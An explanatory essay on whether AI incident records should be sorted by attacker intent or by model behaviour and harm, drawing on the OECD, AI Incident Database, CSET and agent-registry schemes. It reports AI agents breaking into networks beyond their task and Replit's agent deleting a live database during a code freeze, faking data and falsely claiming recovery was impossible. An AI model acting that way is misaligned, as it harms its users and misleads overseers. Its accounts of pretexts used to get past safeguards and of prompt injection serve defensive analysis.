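# Classifying AI misuse incidents by attacker intent or by observed model behavior

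## Intent, model behavior and harm in an incident record

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm. For example, a lawyer files a brief citing court decisions that a drafting tool made up, or a swindler clones a voice and talks a family out of its savings. Only the swindler intended harm, but both events belong in a record of AI incidents. The most comprehensive public record, the AI Incident Database, opened in November 2020. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counted more than 1,200 entries in it.

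An intent-based scheme sorts incidents first by whether anyone meant harm and, if so, who. An outcome-based scheme sorts them by what the system did or what harm followed, regardless of why. A two-axis scheme records intent and behavior in separate fields, either of which can be marked "unknown". The choice of scheme determines what a rise in the number of recorded incidents means and whether an engineer or a prosecutor can use a given entry.

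### Incidents and hazards

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, has published a widely used definition of an AI incident. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to harm. It lists four kinds of harm: harm to people's health, including psychological harm; disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights; and harm to property (including a company's financial loss or damaged reputation), communities or the environment. It defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

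This definition does not depend on intent. Perset and Aranda add that "use" includes both intentional and unintentional misuse, so the fraud and the false citations qualify under the same criteria, and any sorting by motive comes afterwards.

Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether to include near misses. Perset and Aranda classify them as hazards, while the AI Incident Database counts them as incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts them as incidents, and it found no consensus definition as of July 2025. Incident totals can therefore differ even before anyone classifies the events.

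### Three layers of one event

In the voice-cloning fraud, the intent is to get money, the model behavior is producing speech in a relative's voice, and the harm is the loss of the family's savings. Other people have to infer intent, while behavior leaves traces in logs, transcripts or witnesses' memories. Those harmed can usually describe the harm and sometimes put a figure on it.

Intent, model behavior and harm do not always occur together. A family may lose money to a voice-cloning scam even though the software worked exactly as designed. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) write that a scam using a deepfake (synthetic audio or video of real people) can be misuse even if the tool functioned properly. They also describe a voice-cloning victim who is about to transfer the money when a bank employee steps in. In that case, the intent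 and the model behavior are present but the harm is not. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer and nobody relies on it, the guide's editors would usually file the matter as a product error, not an incident.

A record keeper needs a test of causation to connect a system's behavior to harm. Hoffmann looks for a "chain of harm", the series of events between the system's deployment and the damage, and requires a direct link between what the system did and what happened to the victim. Atherton and McGregor use a slightly looser test. Their editors ask whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the system. The system need not be the only cause or even the main one. An editor can apply either test without knowing what the people involved intended.

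Harm can still be hard to judge. In an early classification of incidents in the AI Incident Database, annotators marked 41 as harm caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as "unclear/unknown".

### Degrees of intent, and whose

Intent comes in degrees, and criminal law defines them carefully. The Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute issued in 1962, distinguishes four mental states. Most US states use its classification, according to the institute's site The ALI Adviser. People act purposely when causing the result is their "conscious object". They act knowingly when they know the result is practically certain, whether or not they want it. They act recklessly when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently when they should have been aware of such a risk but were not.

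In the fraud, the swindler acts with purpose. An accomplice who sells him the cloned voice and is aware of what he does with it acts with knowledge. A software company that reads many complaints about fraud and changes nothing is arguably reckless, and one that never considered the possibility may be negligent. Only purpose fully matches what people ordinarily mean by intent. Negligence is hardly intent at all, since negligent people are at fault for failing to think about the harm.

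The Code also applies these states to each element of an offense separately. Someone can know that he is entering a building without permission but be merely reckless about breaking something inside. A single yes/no field for intent can't record that difference.

Hoffmann divides harm into intentional and unintentional because the distinction helps to show which actor a remedy should target. She concedes that in reality "intentionality is a spectrum". Many incidents fall between the two, with developers or deployers who neglected to consider a system's effects or recklessly disregarded harm they could easily have foreseen.

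Four parties can each have a place on this scale. The provider, which Hoffmann calls the "developer", develops an AI system or puts it on the market. The deployer is the organization that uses the system under its own authority. The user is the person who works with it, and an outside attacker tampers with a system that someone else runs. In Hoffmann's illustration, OpenAI builds a customer service chatbot on its GPT-5 model for an insurance company. OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer, and the insurer's customers are the users. With ChatGPT, OpenAI is both developer and deployer. Editors of the AI Incident Database use the labels differently and apply "deployer" to anyone who operated or intentionally used the system, including ordinary users and attackers.

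"Misuse" means using an AI system for a harmful end against the wishes of whoever developed or supplied it, so it requires a user who intends harm and a provider who does not. Hoffmann uses the term "harm by design" when the developer shares the harmful aim, as with apps built to produce fake nude images of real people, and speaks of an attack on the system when someone with harmful intent compromises it from outside. Because misuse depends on what both parties intended, nobody can tell from the model's behavior alone that an event was misuse.

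### One break-in, four users

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent (a model that can use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) probes a company's network for weaknesses. It finds one, gets in, opens a file of customer records and reports back to its user. The case has four versions, which differ only in who the user is.

In one version, the user is a criminal who gives the model a pretext, or false innocent explanation, by claiming that the company hired him to test its security. Fortune (2025) described a real case in which attackers allegedly posed as a legitimate cybersecurity firm while using Anthropic's Claude Code against about 30 targets. Anthropic identified the attackers "with high confidence" as a Chinese state-sponsored group. In a second version, the user really is the hired tester. In a third, he is a student who has permission to test one practice machine but continues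 into the rest of the network to see how far he can get. In the last, an office worker asks for a summary of the company's suppliers, and the model breaks in on its own. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked the AI company Hugging Face and three other firms in much the same way.

| User | What the user told the model | What the user intended | What the model did |
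|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | "The company hired me to test its security" (false) | To steal the records | Probed the network, got in, opened the file |
| Authorized tester | "The company hired me to test its security" (true) | To find the weakness so that the company can repair it | Probed the network, got in, opened the file |
| Student | "I have permission to test" (true of one machine) | To satisfy his curiosity, knowing that he had passed the limit | Probed the network, got in, opened the file |
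| Office worker | "Summarize this company's suppliers" | To get a summary | Probed the network, got in, opened the file |

The last column is the same for all four events, so sorting by behavior alone puts them in one class, while sorting by intent spreads them over several. In Model Penal Code terms, the criminal acts purposely. The student knows that he is trespassing and is at most reckless about any damage. The tester intends the intrusion but no harm, and the office worker intends neither.

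Harm does not correspond neatly to either column. The company agreed to the tester's intrusion, so her reading of the file wronged nobody and, barring some accident, there is no incident to record. In the other versions, customer data reached a person or machine not authorized to have it. The tester's case differs because she had permission, which a contract establishes and an outsider can ask to see. Her intrusion would have been authorized even if her motive were bad, and the student's harmless curiosity does not authorize him to explore the network. An outcome-based scheme can therefore leave out motives, but it sometimes needs facts about the setting, such as whether there was permission.

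Someone else may be at fault even when the user is innocent. The office worker's employer may have given the agent wide access and no supervision, and the provider may have sold it after seeing it behave this way in tests. Either could be negligent or reckless. Atherton and McGregor offer editors three overlapping "lenses" for such cases: misuse, failure and security. The criminal's version is plainly misuse and the office worker's looks like failure, but the criminal's version might also count as a failure by the provider if a flimsy pretext was enough to get past its safeguards.

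One person can fit more than one row of the table. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortionist who also claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into and extorted.

### Who keeps the records

Three kinds of record keeper would come across the break-in, and each would see a different part of it.

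Public databases rely mostly on news reports. The AI Incident Database also uses court filings, regulators' notices and company disclosures, and anyone may submit a report. Its editors record public allegations without judging whether they are true, and Atherton and McGregor advise them to usually leave their own interpretation of anyone's intent out of the description. The OECD's process is more automated. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news platform processes over 150,000 articles a day, and language models search roughly 1,000 AI-related events from those articles to find around ten incidents or hazards. The monitor adds articles to an event for up to four days, so later coverage will probably appear as a separate event. This matters for intent because a confession or a verdict seldom comes that soon.

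The OECD acknowledges that its monitor probably captures only a subset of incidents, and that subset is skewed. Hoffmann warns that a database built on journalism overrepresents attention-grabbing incidents, so human misuse of generative AI may crowd out less newsworthy kinds of harm. The criminal's break-in is the most likely of the four to be reported in the news. The tester's report would go unpublished, and the office worker might never learn what the agent had done.

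AI providers have the account logs. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how its investigators detect suspicious activity on its Claude models, review what the person did and how, and identify them "where the evidence allows". In the invented case, a provider could read the request and follow each step the model took. The log would make the office worker's innocence fairly obvious. But the criminal and the tester typed the same sentence, and the proof of which one was lying is in the company's files, not the provider's. A provider will often know little about the harm either, because the criminal sells the records somewhere else.

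Outsiders see only a selection of what is in the logs. Companies publish threat reports about actors they caught abusing their products, and Anthropic states that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. For a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only those with enough detail for a thorough assessment, out of a larger number of bans in that period. Automated detection also has gaps. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

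Companies must file reports with regulators only when an event meets a legal threshold, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure under the EU's AI Act. These filings can contain technical facts that no journalist would obtain. The European Commission's template, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, calls for the exact product and version, the dates, what went wrong and the likely cause, with the definitive root cause left to a final report. Regulators therefore read the company's own account first, and the company may know only what is in its logs about who was using the system.

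The OECD paper *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a common form with 29 criteria, seven of them compulsory. The compulsory criteria include severity, type of harm and the system's relation to the incident. A separate entry for use in an "unintended/wrongful way" is optional. The compulsory part covers intent only in a single option that combines "overreliance and intentional misuse". A person reporting an incident would therefore tick the same box for a doctor who trusts a diagnostic tool too much and a stalker who uses facial recognition on a victim, and would have to explain the difference in the space beside it.

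## The case for sorting incidents by what the attacker intended

The central argument for sorting incidents by intent is that people record incidents so that somebody can act on them, and the right action depends on whether anyone meant harm and, if so, who. The OECD's proposed form would put a doctor who trusts a diagnostic tool too much in the same category as a stalker who uses facial recognition on a victim, but few remedies would suit both cases. Better training or a tool that shows how uncertain it is might help the doctor, while the police and whoever can close the stalker's account should deal with him.

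### Six mechanisms and their remedies

Hoffmann develops this argument in detail. She reviewed more than 200 incidents in the AI Incident Database and derived six "mechanisms" by which AI leads to harm. She then checked the six against a random sample of 200, because the original incidents were not randomly selected and the database had grown by more than half since the work began in 2023.

| Mechanism | Who means harm | Example | Suggested remedy |
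|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer, and usually the user | Apps that make fake nude images of real people | Prohibition, or strict oversight where society accepts the harm, as in war |
| Misuse | The user | Users of the forum 4chan cloning celebrities' voices for hateful recordings | Limits on what the model will produce; restricted access to the most capable models |
| Attack on an AI system | The attacker | Prompts that trick a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards | Backup checks, so that no essential output rests on a single input |
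| AI failure | Nobody | An Arkansas algorithm that miscalculated disabled people's hours of home care | Testing, standards and a way to appeal |
| Failure of human oversight | Nobody | Reviewers approving a faulty system's accusations of cheating | Systems and workplaces designed so that people can catch errors |
| Integration harm | Nobody | Starbucks's scheduling software, which left workers with erratic hours | An impact assessment before deployment |

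The three intentional mechanisms differ in who wants the harm. The developer of a "nudify" app shares its users' aim, so asking that developer for better safeguards makes little sense. ElevenLabs, whose voice software the 4chan users exploited, had no such aim and could restrict its product.

The unintentional mechanisms differ in what went wrong. The testing organization ETS used voice recognition to catch people who sat an English test on someone else's behalf. Over three years the software flagged 97% of recordings, an obvious sign of trouble. Two reviewers had to agree before a result was invalidated, but they invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the UK government canceled visas as a result. Better software would have helped, and so would reviewers willing to overrule it. In Chicago, a gunfire detection system led to about 70 police dispatches a day, and officers took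 longer to reach people who had called 911. Hoffmann treats this as integration harm because the trouble came from adding the detector to a police force with a limited number of officers.

Intent matters most when two incidents look the same from outside. A fake nude picture of a classmate might come from a nudify app or from a general-purpose image generator whose safeguards a student bypassed. The injury is the same, but a regulator has to act against the developer of the nudify app, whereas the developer of the general-purpose generator can help solve the problem. Hoffmann separates harm by design from misuse for this reason, although outsiders often can't tell which kind of system made a given image.

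She makes a similar comparison between two companies. The Korean internet company Naver allegedly rigged its shopping search to favor its own products, which reduced its competitors' sales. Starbucks's software cut costs but made its workers' income unpredictable. Both algorithms did what their owners wanted, and both caused economic loss. But Naver's alleged conduct calls for an antitrust case, while Starbucks might have avoided the problem by consulting its staff.

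Intent is less useful in the lower half of the table. AI failure contributed to 89 of the 200 incidents in Hoffmann's random sample, and most of the sample was unintentional. To tell these incidents apart, she has to ask what the system and the people around it did, as an outcome-based scheme does. An engineer would learn very little from a record showing only that nobody meant harm. The argument therefore supports dividing incidents by intent first, and it is strongest for the minority of cases that have an attacker.

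### What an identified actor makes possible

For that minority, Hoffmann argues, a known attacker or malicious user allows a remedy aimed at that person. Closing a criminal's account doesn't affect honest users, but the alternative, changing the model for everyone, can make it less useful to them. A model generally lacks the context to recognize a malicious purpose, so a safeguard against writing phishing emails will probably block some honest emails too, and a safeguard against malware can make the model worse at ordinary programming.

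An actor's identity also connects events that would otherwise look unrelated. OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes actors who use different AI models at different points in their work. The company's October 2025 report of the same name describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that had come back after an earlier disruption and was using ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. Each company involved would have seen only part of this activity, and a request for a video prompt is unremarkable by itself.

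Anthropic made a similar connection with a Russian espionage group that it calls GTG-20006. The group took over the WiFi systems of hotel suppliers to infect guests' devices, a method that Microsoft had described in July 2026. Anthropic's attribution also fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state hacking group. Once defenders know who an attacker is, they can combine what several companies know about the same people.

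An investigator who records only the account and the model's behavior can blame the victim of a theft, because attackers sometimes use stolen API keys. These are the codes that let a customer's software use a model and are used to bill the customer. According to Anthropic, one hacktivist campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, and such activity appears to come from the key's rightful owner.

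Stolen keys also make attackers hard to stop. Another group, GTG-50020, switched to its victims' keys as soon as it had them, and attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Canceling a stolen key cuts off the customer as well as the thief, and the thief may have other keys. Bans by country can be evaded too. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia or China, but the operators it caught there used VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

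Prosecution is the least proven of the benefits. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe passing information to the authorities, but a referral does not guarantee a trial. Anthropic traced one espionage operation, GTG-10007, to operators who probably live in the Chinese city of Changsha, identified two of them as undergraduates, and banned the operators' accounts. The case is unlikely ever to reach court, because the group's targets included foreign governments and its collection work matched the priorities of Chinese state intelligence.

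### Harmless requests with a hidden purpose

Some misuse is very hard to detect from the model's behavior alone. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described two influence campaigns, "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines". Dark Clark was a Russian operation that ran a supposed research center in Latin America and tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports for a superior, which is also a common request from ordinary office workers.

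Even the center's employees seem not to have known whom they worked for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that they apparently did their research in good faith and that much of what the center published was their original work. In Bogus Bylines, Iranian operators invented seven journalists and asked ChatGPT to improve their articles and draft pitches to editors, as a real freelancer might. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles.

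OpenAI's definition of covert influence operations depends on such concealment. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines them as deceptive attempts to manipulate opinion or politics "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them", so the category cannot be defined without facts about the actors.

Sorting by outcome could capture some of the harm in these campaigns. Dark Clark's operators also used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, and some of their false claims spread far enough to draw official denials, so an outcome-based record could include those claims. Bogus Bylines would be harder to include, because its social media comments attracted few views and its articles might have been unobjectionable from a real writer. An intent-based scheme can include a deception that hasn't yet done any measurable damage.

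### "Intentional" does not have to mean malicious

However, some intent fields don't record an attacker's aim. The AI Incident Database publishes labels based on the causal taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects AI risks from many earlier sources. The taxonomy has three fields: entity is the main cause of the risk (AI, human or other), intent is whether the risk was intentional, unintentional or other, and timing is whether it arose before or after deployment.

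The scheme derives from Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 paper *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence*. Yampolskiy classified systems by whether they become dangerous before or after deployment, and by whether this happens on purpose, by mistake, through their environment, or independently. The MIT taxonomy keeps his division by time but treats who or what caused a risk and whether it was intentional as separate questions. Yampolskiy had not defined deployment, so the MIT researchers took it to mean use by end users and not just by developers.

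In this taxonomy, intent refers to whether a risk occurs "as an expected or unexpected outcome from pursuing a goal", so a harm can be intentional without ill will. If Starbucks's managers had expected the software to disrupt their workers' lives and had used it anyway to save money, the harm would count as intentional even though nobody wanted it. In Model Penal Code terms, the definition covers people who act knowingly as well as those who act purposely.

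The difference shows up in the counts. In July 2026 the database's page listed 988 incidents with MIT labels:

| Field | Label | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional | 416 |
| Intent | Unintentional | 560 |
| Intent | Other | 12 |
| Entity | AI | 699 |
| Entity | Human | 281 |
| Entity | Other | 8 |
| Risk domain | Malicious actors and misuse | 283 |

At least 133 of the 416 incidents labeled intentional, nearly a third, are filed under something other than malice or misuse, such as discrimination or privacy. That minimum assumes that all 283 incidents in the malicious domain were intentional, and the true number could be higher, since some of them may have a different intent label. Someone estimating the share of AI incidents that involve bad actors could get 42% from the intent field or 29% from the domain field.

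In the entity field, at least 127 of the 416 intentional incidents have AI as their main cause, because only 281 incidents have a human cause and eight are marked "other" (416 − 281 − 8 = 127). These labels don't necessarily mean that the AI intended harm. The taxonomy attributes a risk to AI when it arises from the system's own decisions or actions, such as generating harmful content. A swindler's deepfake could therefore be labeled both "AI" and "intentional", with no record of the swindler. Some of the 127 may also be mislabeled, because the labels come from an automated process developed by the researcher Simon Mylius.

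These figures are a reason not to use the MIT field to find attackers, though it wasn't designed for that. They are less of a problem for Hoffmann, who asks who intended the harm itself. The answer to her question is more useful but harder to determine, because it requires judging what someone aimed to do and not just what they expected to happen.

### Threat reports as records of actors

AI companies' threat reports are the most purely intent-based records published regularly. The companies start with someone who was abusing a product and then describe what that person did, so the reports leave out events that involved no such person.

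Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It sorts the cases into seven areas of harm: hacking, covert influence, surveillance, fraud, misuse of biology, work on conventional weapons, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). It labels cases with the actor's GTG ("Generative Threat Group") number and sometimes gives the aliases of individual members. Anthropic also tries to estimate "uplift", or how much faster, wider and deeper AI made an attack.

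Anthropic counts its cyber cases by actor or operation, so a single case can be very large. GTG-20006 is one case, but the group targeted more than 20 organizations and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a single North African authority. GTG-50014 combines several suspected affiliates of the extortion collective ShinyHunters. They had their own tools and ways of working, but Anthropic judged from their methods and aims that they belonged to one operation. If it had judged otherwise, it would have counted the same break-ins as several cases. A database that counts harmful events might have dozens of entries for either group, or none if no journalist heard of the break-ins.

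Company investigators evidently see a kind of misuse that seldom reaches a public database. Of the 283 malicious-actor incidents in the AI Incident Database, 193 concern fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and 84 concern disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale. If each incident has only one subcategory, that leaves six for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm combined. Anthropic's GTG-10007 case alone involved about fifty targeted organizations.

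OpenAI counts clusters of accounts it has banned, and names the campaign more often than the people. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two clusters from China, "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs", but doesn't give the number of accounts in either. For each cluster, OpenAI describes the actor and then the behavior, and assesses impact on the Breakout Scale. The Council on Foreign Relations explains in *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* that this scale has six levels and measures how far an influence operation spreads. OpenAI put the activity it reported in June in the lowest category. Bot Mutiny reports that Dark Clark reached Category 5, the first operation OpenAI had disrupted at that level.

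A company can name a campaign while knowing little about who was responsible. OpenAI did not attribute Dark Clark to a specific group, Antoniuk reports, though it saw signs of a link to an organization that reportedly succeeded the influence operations of the late Russian oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin. It did not identify the people behind Bogus Bylines or the outlets that ran their articles. In the Tech and Tariffs case, it could not establish which institution the operators belonged to. In such cases the purpose may be fairly clear, but the operators' identity, which tracing and prosecution require, is unknown.

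Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in September, covers hostile uses of Google's Gemini models and of other firms' tools. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, it follows how espionage groups, criminals and influence operators use AI through the stages of an attack. For the May 2026 edition, the group also drew on the work of Mandiant, Google's incident response business, which investigates break-ins for victims. Google can therefore see some attacks from the victim's side, which a provider with only account logs cannot. Its analysts traditionally give hacking groups codes, such as APT for "advanced persistent threat" and UNC for clusters they have not yet categorized.

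All three companies leave out harm that nobody intended. The case of the office worker whose agent broke into a supplier's network would not fit any of Anthropic's seven areas, and Google reports on adversarial misuse. The companies also don't publish everything they catch. Anthropic selects its most notable and novel cases, and a company's interests could influence what it finds notable. Both of OpenAI's June cases involved criticism of American AI or technology policy, and one was linked to accounts that spread false claims about OpenAI. Neither campaign appeared to reach many people.

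Critics of intent-based records can fairly object that published cases are selected, so their counts don't show how common misuse is. If a company published ten operations one year and twenty the next, misuse might have doubled, or the company might have hired more investigators or lowered its standard for publication. Readers can't tell why the number rose without knowing how many cases the company left out.

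The companies can reply that they never set out to measure misuse. Anthropic says it publishes because it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use, and it hopes other developers will recognize similar patterns on their own platforms. OpenAI wants to help industry, governments and the public identify and disrupt foreign manipulation. Such warnings have to be accurate and specific but not necessarily representative. Defenders can use Anthropic's lists of attackers' network addresses even if the case they came from was unusual.

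That is a good defense of the case studies but a poor one of the general conclusions that accompany them. Anthropic also uses its cyber cases to argue that AI's role in such operations has become "increasingly autonomous", and notes that AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the operations it describes. Investigators who pick the most novel cases will tend to pick the most autonomous ones, even if ordinary misuse has not changed.

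## The case for sorting incidents by what the model did and what harm followed

No threat report would cover what happened to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, in July 2025. He was testing a coding agent from the company Replit during a code freeze, when nobody may change the live system. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, the agent reportedly deleted the company's live database anyway. It also produced fake data and test results, and delayed recovery by falsely saying the deletion was irreversible. Fortune (2025) reported that the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

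Nobody attacked SaaStr, and Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes, so nearly everything worth recording concerns what the agent did and what SaaStr lost.

One argument for outcome-based schemes is that their evidence is easier to check. A deletion leaves commands in a log, and the data is missing. Two people who read the log can agree that the agent deleted the database without judging anyone's state of mind, and if they disagree, they can point to the line in dispute. The agent's own explanations deserve less trust. Fortune reported that under questioning it described running unauthorized commands and "panicking in response to empty queries". Anyone with the log can check whether the agent ran those commands, but not whether it panicked.

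Sorting by behavior and harm also reflects what victims experience. A company loses the same work whether a vandal or a faulty agent deletes its database. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), an analysis of 499 publicly reported incidents, found that most resulted from the way people used a system but harmed someone other than the user. Those victims may never learn who the user was, let alone what the user wanted, but they can still describe what happened to them.

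Sorting incidents by behavior is different from sorting them by harm, although people often treat the two as one. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle, and drives through. If the car hits a pedestrian, there is harm. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss, and if the junction is empty, the fault is only a sign of possible harm later. The car behaves identically each time, so the three cases belong in one category by behavior but three by harm. Very different behaviors can also lead to the same kind of harm. For example, cloning a voice and deleting a database can both cost a company money.

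### Sorting by harm

The OECD's definitions, which Perset and Aranda set out, are the best-known example of sorting by harm. Incidents and hazards involve the same four kinds of harm and differ only in whether the harm has happened or plausibly could happen.

The OECD has automated that decision for its news monitor. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated, based on a summary of each event. The same two models then label every article about the event, and the monitor uses the most common label. If the summary suggests an incident but two of three articles describe a hazard, the monitor lists a hazard. A third model uses three articles from different outlets to record the type of harm, its severity and the affected groups.

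Counting articles is a crude way to establish whether harm occurred. If two early articles reported that a patient might be injured and a later one confirmed the injury, the count would favor the two early ones. But any reader can open the same articles and dispute the label without guessing at a motive.

Hoffmann and Frase built a separate scheme, the CSET AI Harm Framework, after a year of annotating about 100 incidents. (CSET is the Georgetown center where Hoffmann later developed her six mechanisms.) An "AI harm" must have four elements:

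- an entity, such as a person, a company or the natural environment;
- a harm event, meaning that the entity definitely suffered harm, or a harm issue, meaning that it reasonably could have;
- a direct link between the harm and the behavior of an AI system;
- an AI system, which each organization using the framework defines for itself.

A harm is directly linked to an AI system only if it would not have occurred had the system been absent or behaved differently. A driverless metro train crashed into a wall in Delhi in 2017 because staff had not applied the brakes after a maintenance check, so that crash does not meet the test. The death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber car in Arizona in 2018 does, because the car's model did not reliably recognize jaywalkers as pedestrians and detected her too late.

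The framework also divides harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost income, is material, so a third party can observe and verify it. Intangible harm, such as psychological distress or a damaged reputation, usually has to be inferred from its effects. CSET's annotators agreed most consistently about deaths and disagreed more about intangible harm. In one case, a Scottish soccer club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people might see only an inconvenience, while others might think the referee or the fans suffered distress.

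This disagreement limits the claim that strangers can check a label. The claim is convincing for injuries and financial losses, but much less so for distress. In the version of the framework that CSET applied to the AI Incident Database, Hoffmann and Frase stopped trying to separate actual from potential intangible harm, partly because news reports seldom gave enough detail.

CSET's version for the database has a field for whether a system was designed to be harmful, but the answer doesn't affect whether an event counts as harm. The categories have outlasted the original project. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses ten of them, adds three more (psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation and abuse), and has language models rate each incident's severity on a five-level scale.

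### Sorting by behavior or failure

Harm categories give an engineer little idea of what went wrong. To record this, Pittaras and McGregor (2023) proposed a taxonomy called Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF). An annotator records the system's intended task, such as face recognition; the technology it uses, such as a transformer (the type of neural network behind most chatbots); and the technical cause of the failure, such as training data that misrepresents some group.

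News reports rarely contain such details, so an expert has to infer many of them. GMF therefore has two versions of each field. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines a "known" label as almost certainly correct and a "potential" label as probably correct. Annotators attach the passage from a report that supports each label and can add their reasoning. The page lists 68 incidents with a known "generalization failure", in which a system typically performs badly in conditions unlike those it was trained on, and another 24 with a potential one.

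GMF is not purely observational. "The car ran a red light" describes behavior, but "generalization failure" is a theory about why it happened, and two engineers could watch the same recording and disagree about the cause. The "potential" labels at least mark where an expert is guessing.

The taxonomy also reflects the period when it was made. The most common known goal is autonomous driving, with 37 incidents, and the most common known technology is visual object detection, with 74. Sidhu and colleagues warn that technology-based categories can become outdated, so that new incidents accumulate under "other". They add that none of the database's taxonomies covers all of its incidents.

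*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer scheme for AI agents. As of September 2026, the registry contained 487 records of events that came to light from 2022 onward. Each record requires a source that the curators have retrieved and a verbatim quotation from it. The curators set aside 52 leads that did not meet this standard.

Every record must have fields for the kind of system involved, how independently it acted, what triggered the action, what safeguards existed and whether they held. Curators may mark a field as unknown but may not omit it. Kumar and colleagues found that other public databases did not consistently require this combination of fields. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* site compares the result to CVE, the public catalog that gives each software vulnerability a permanent number.

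A separate field shows whether anyone suffered harm. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data. No customer is known to have lost anything, so the registry lists the event as "demonstrated." It lists Replit's deletion as "realized." Of the 487 records, 285 are vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations, and only five of those involved realized harm. The other 202 are observed attacks and accidents, and 179 of those involved realized harm.

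Sorting by mechanism can also show what a safety test leaves out. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker hides instructions in the material an agent reads. The registry has 92 safety failures that no adversary triggered, and InjecAgent tests for none of them. An agent could pass every case and still delete databases on its own. The finding is useful to their employer, which they disclose sells security products for agents, but readers can verify it from the test cases.

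### The Replit deletion in four schemes

The table shows how each scheme classifies the deletion. The OECD values come from the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025). Kumar and colleagues give the level of autonomy and the realized harm. The other values come from applying each scheme's published rules to the reported facts.

| Scheme | Field | Value |
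|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | Incident or hazard | Incident |
| | Harm types | Economic/property; reputational |
| | Affected stakeholders | Business |
| | AI system task | Content generation; interaction support/chatbots |
| CSET framework | Entity | SaaStr, Lemkin and users of the database |
| | Event or issue | Harm event |
| | Type of harm | Tangible or intangible, depending on how the annotator classes lost data |
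| | Direct link | Yes: without the agent's commands the data would have survived |
| | AI system | Replit's coding agent |
| GMF | Goal | Code generation (known) |
| | Technology | Transformer (known) |
| | Technical failure | Unsafe exposure or access (potential); misinformation generation hazard (potential) |
| Agent Incident Registry | Disclosure class | Safety failure |
| | Realized harm | Yes |
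| | Causal role | Agent acted |
| | Autonomy | Semi-autonomous |
| | Attack surface | Coding agent |
| | Trigger | Autonomous action, no adversary |
| | Safeguard | Code freeze and instructions, which did not hold |

The OECD's entry records who was harmed and how, but none of its fields shows that the agent ran destructive commands. Its "content generation" label would also fit a chatbot that wrote a bad essay. The entry's machine-written explanation attributes the event to "malfunction and misuse", although nobody misused anything. The mistake is harmless here because the event qualifies as an incident either way.

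CSET's rules don't make clear whether the loss of the data itself is tangible harm. A missing database is easy to verify, which suggests that it is. But the framework counts damage to intangible property as intangible harm, and the version for the AI Incident Database limits tangible harm to injury, financial loss and physical damage. An annotator could still classify the loss as tangible by treating the database as damaged infrastructure or by finding evidence of a financial loss.

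The GMF classification is uncertain because the public reports don't establish the cause. The model may have lost track of its instructions, or Replit may have given it access it should never have had. The registry records what happened, so its classification doesn't depend on the cause. It classes the agent as semi-autonomous because the agent issued several consequential commands without approval for each one, but within a task that a user had given it.

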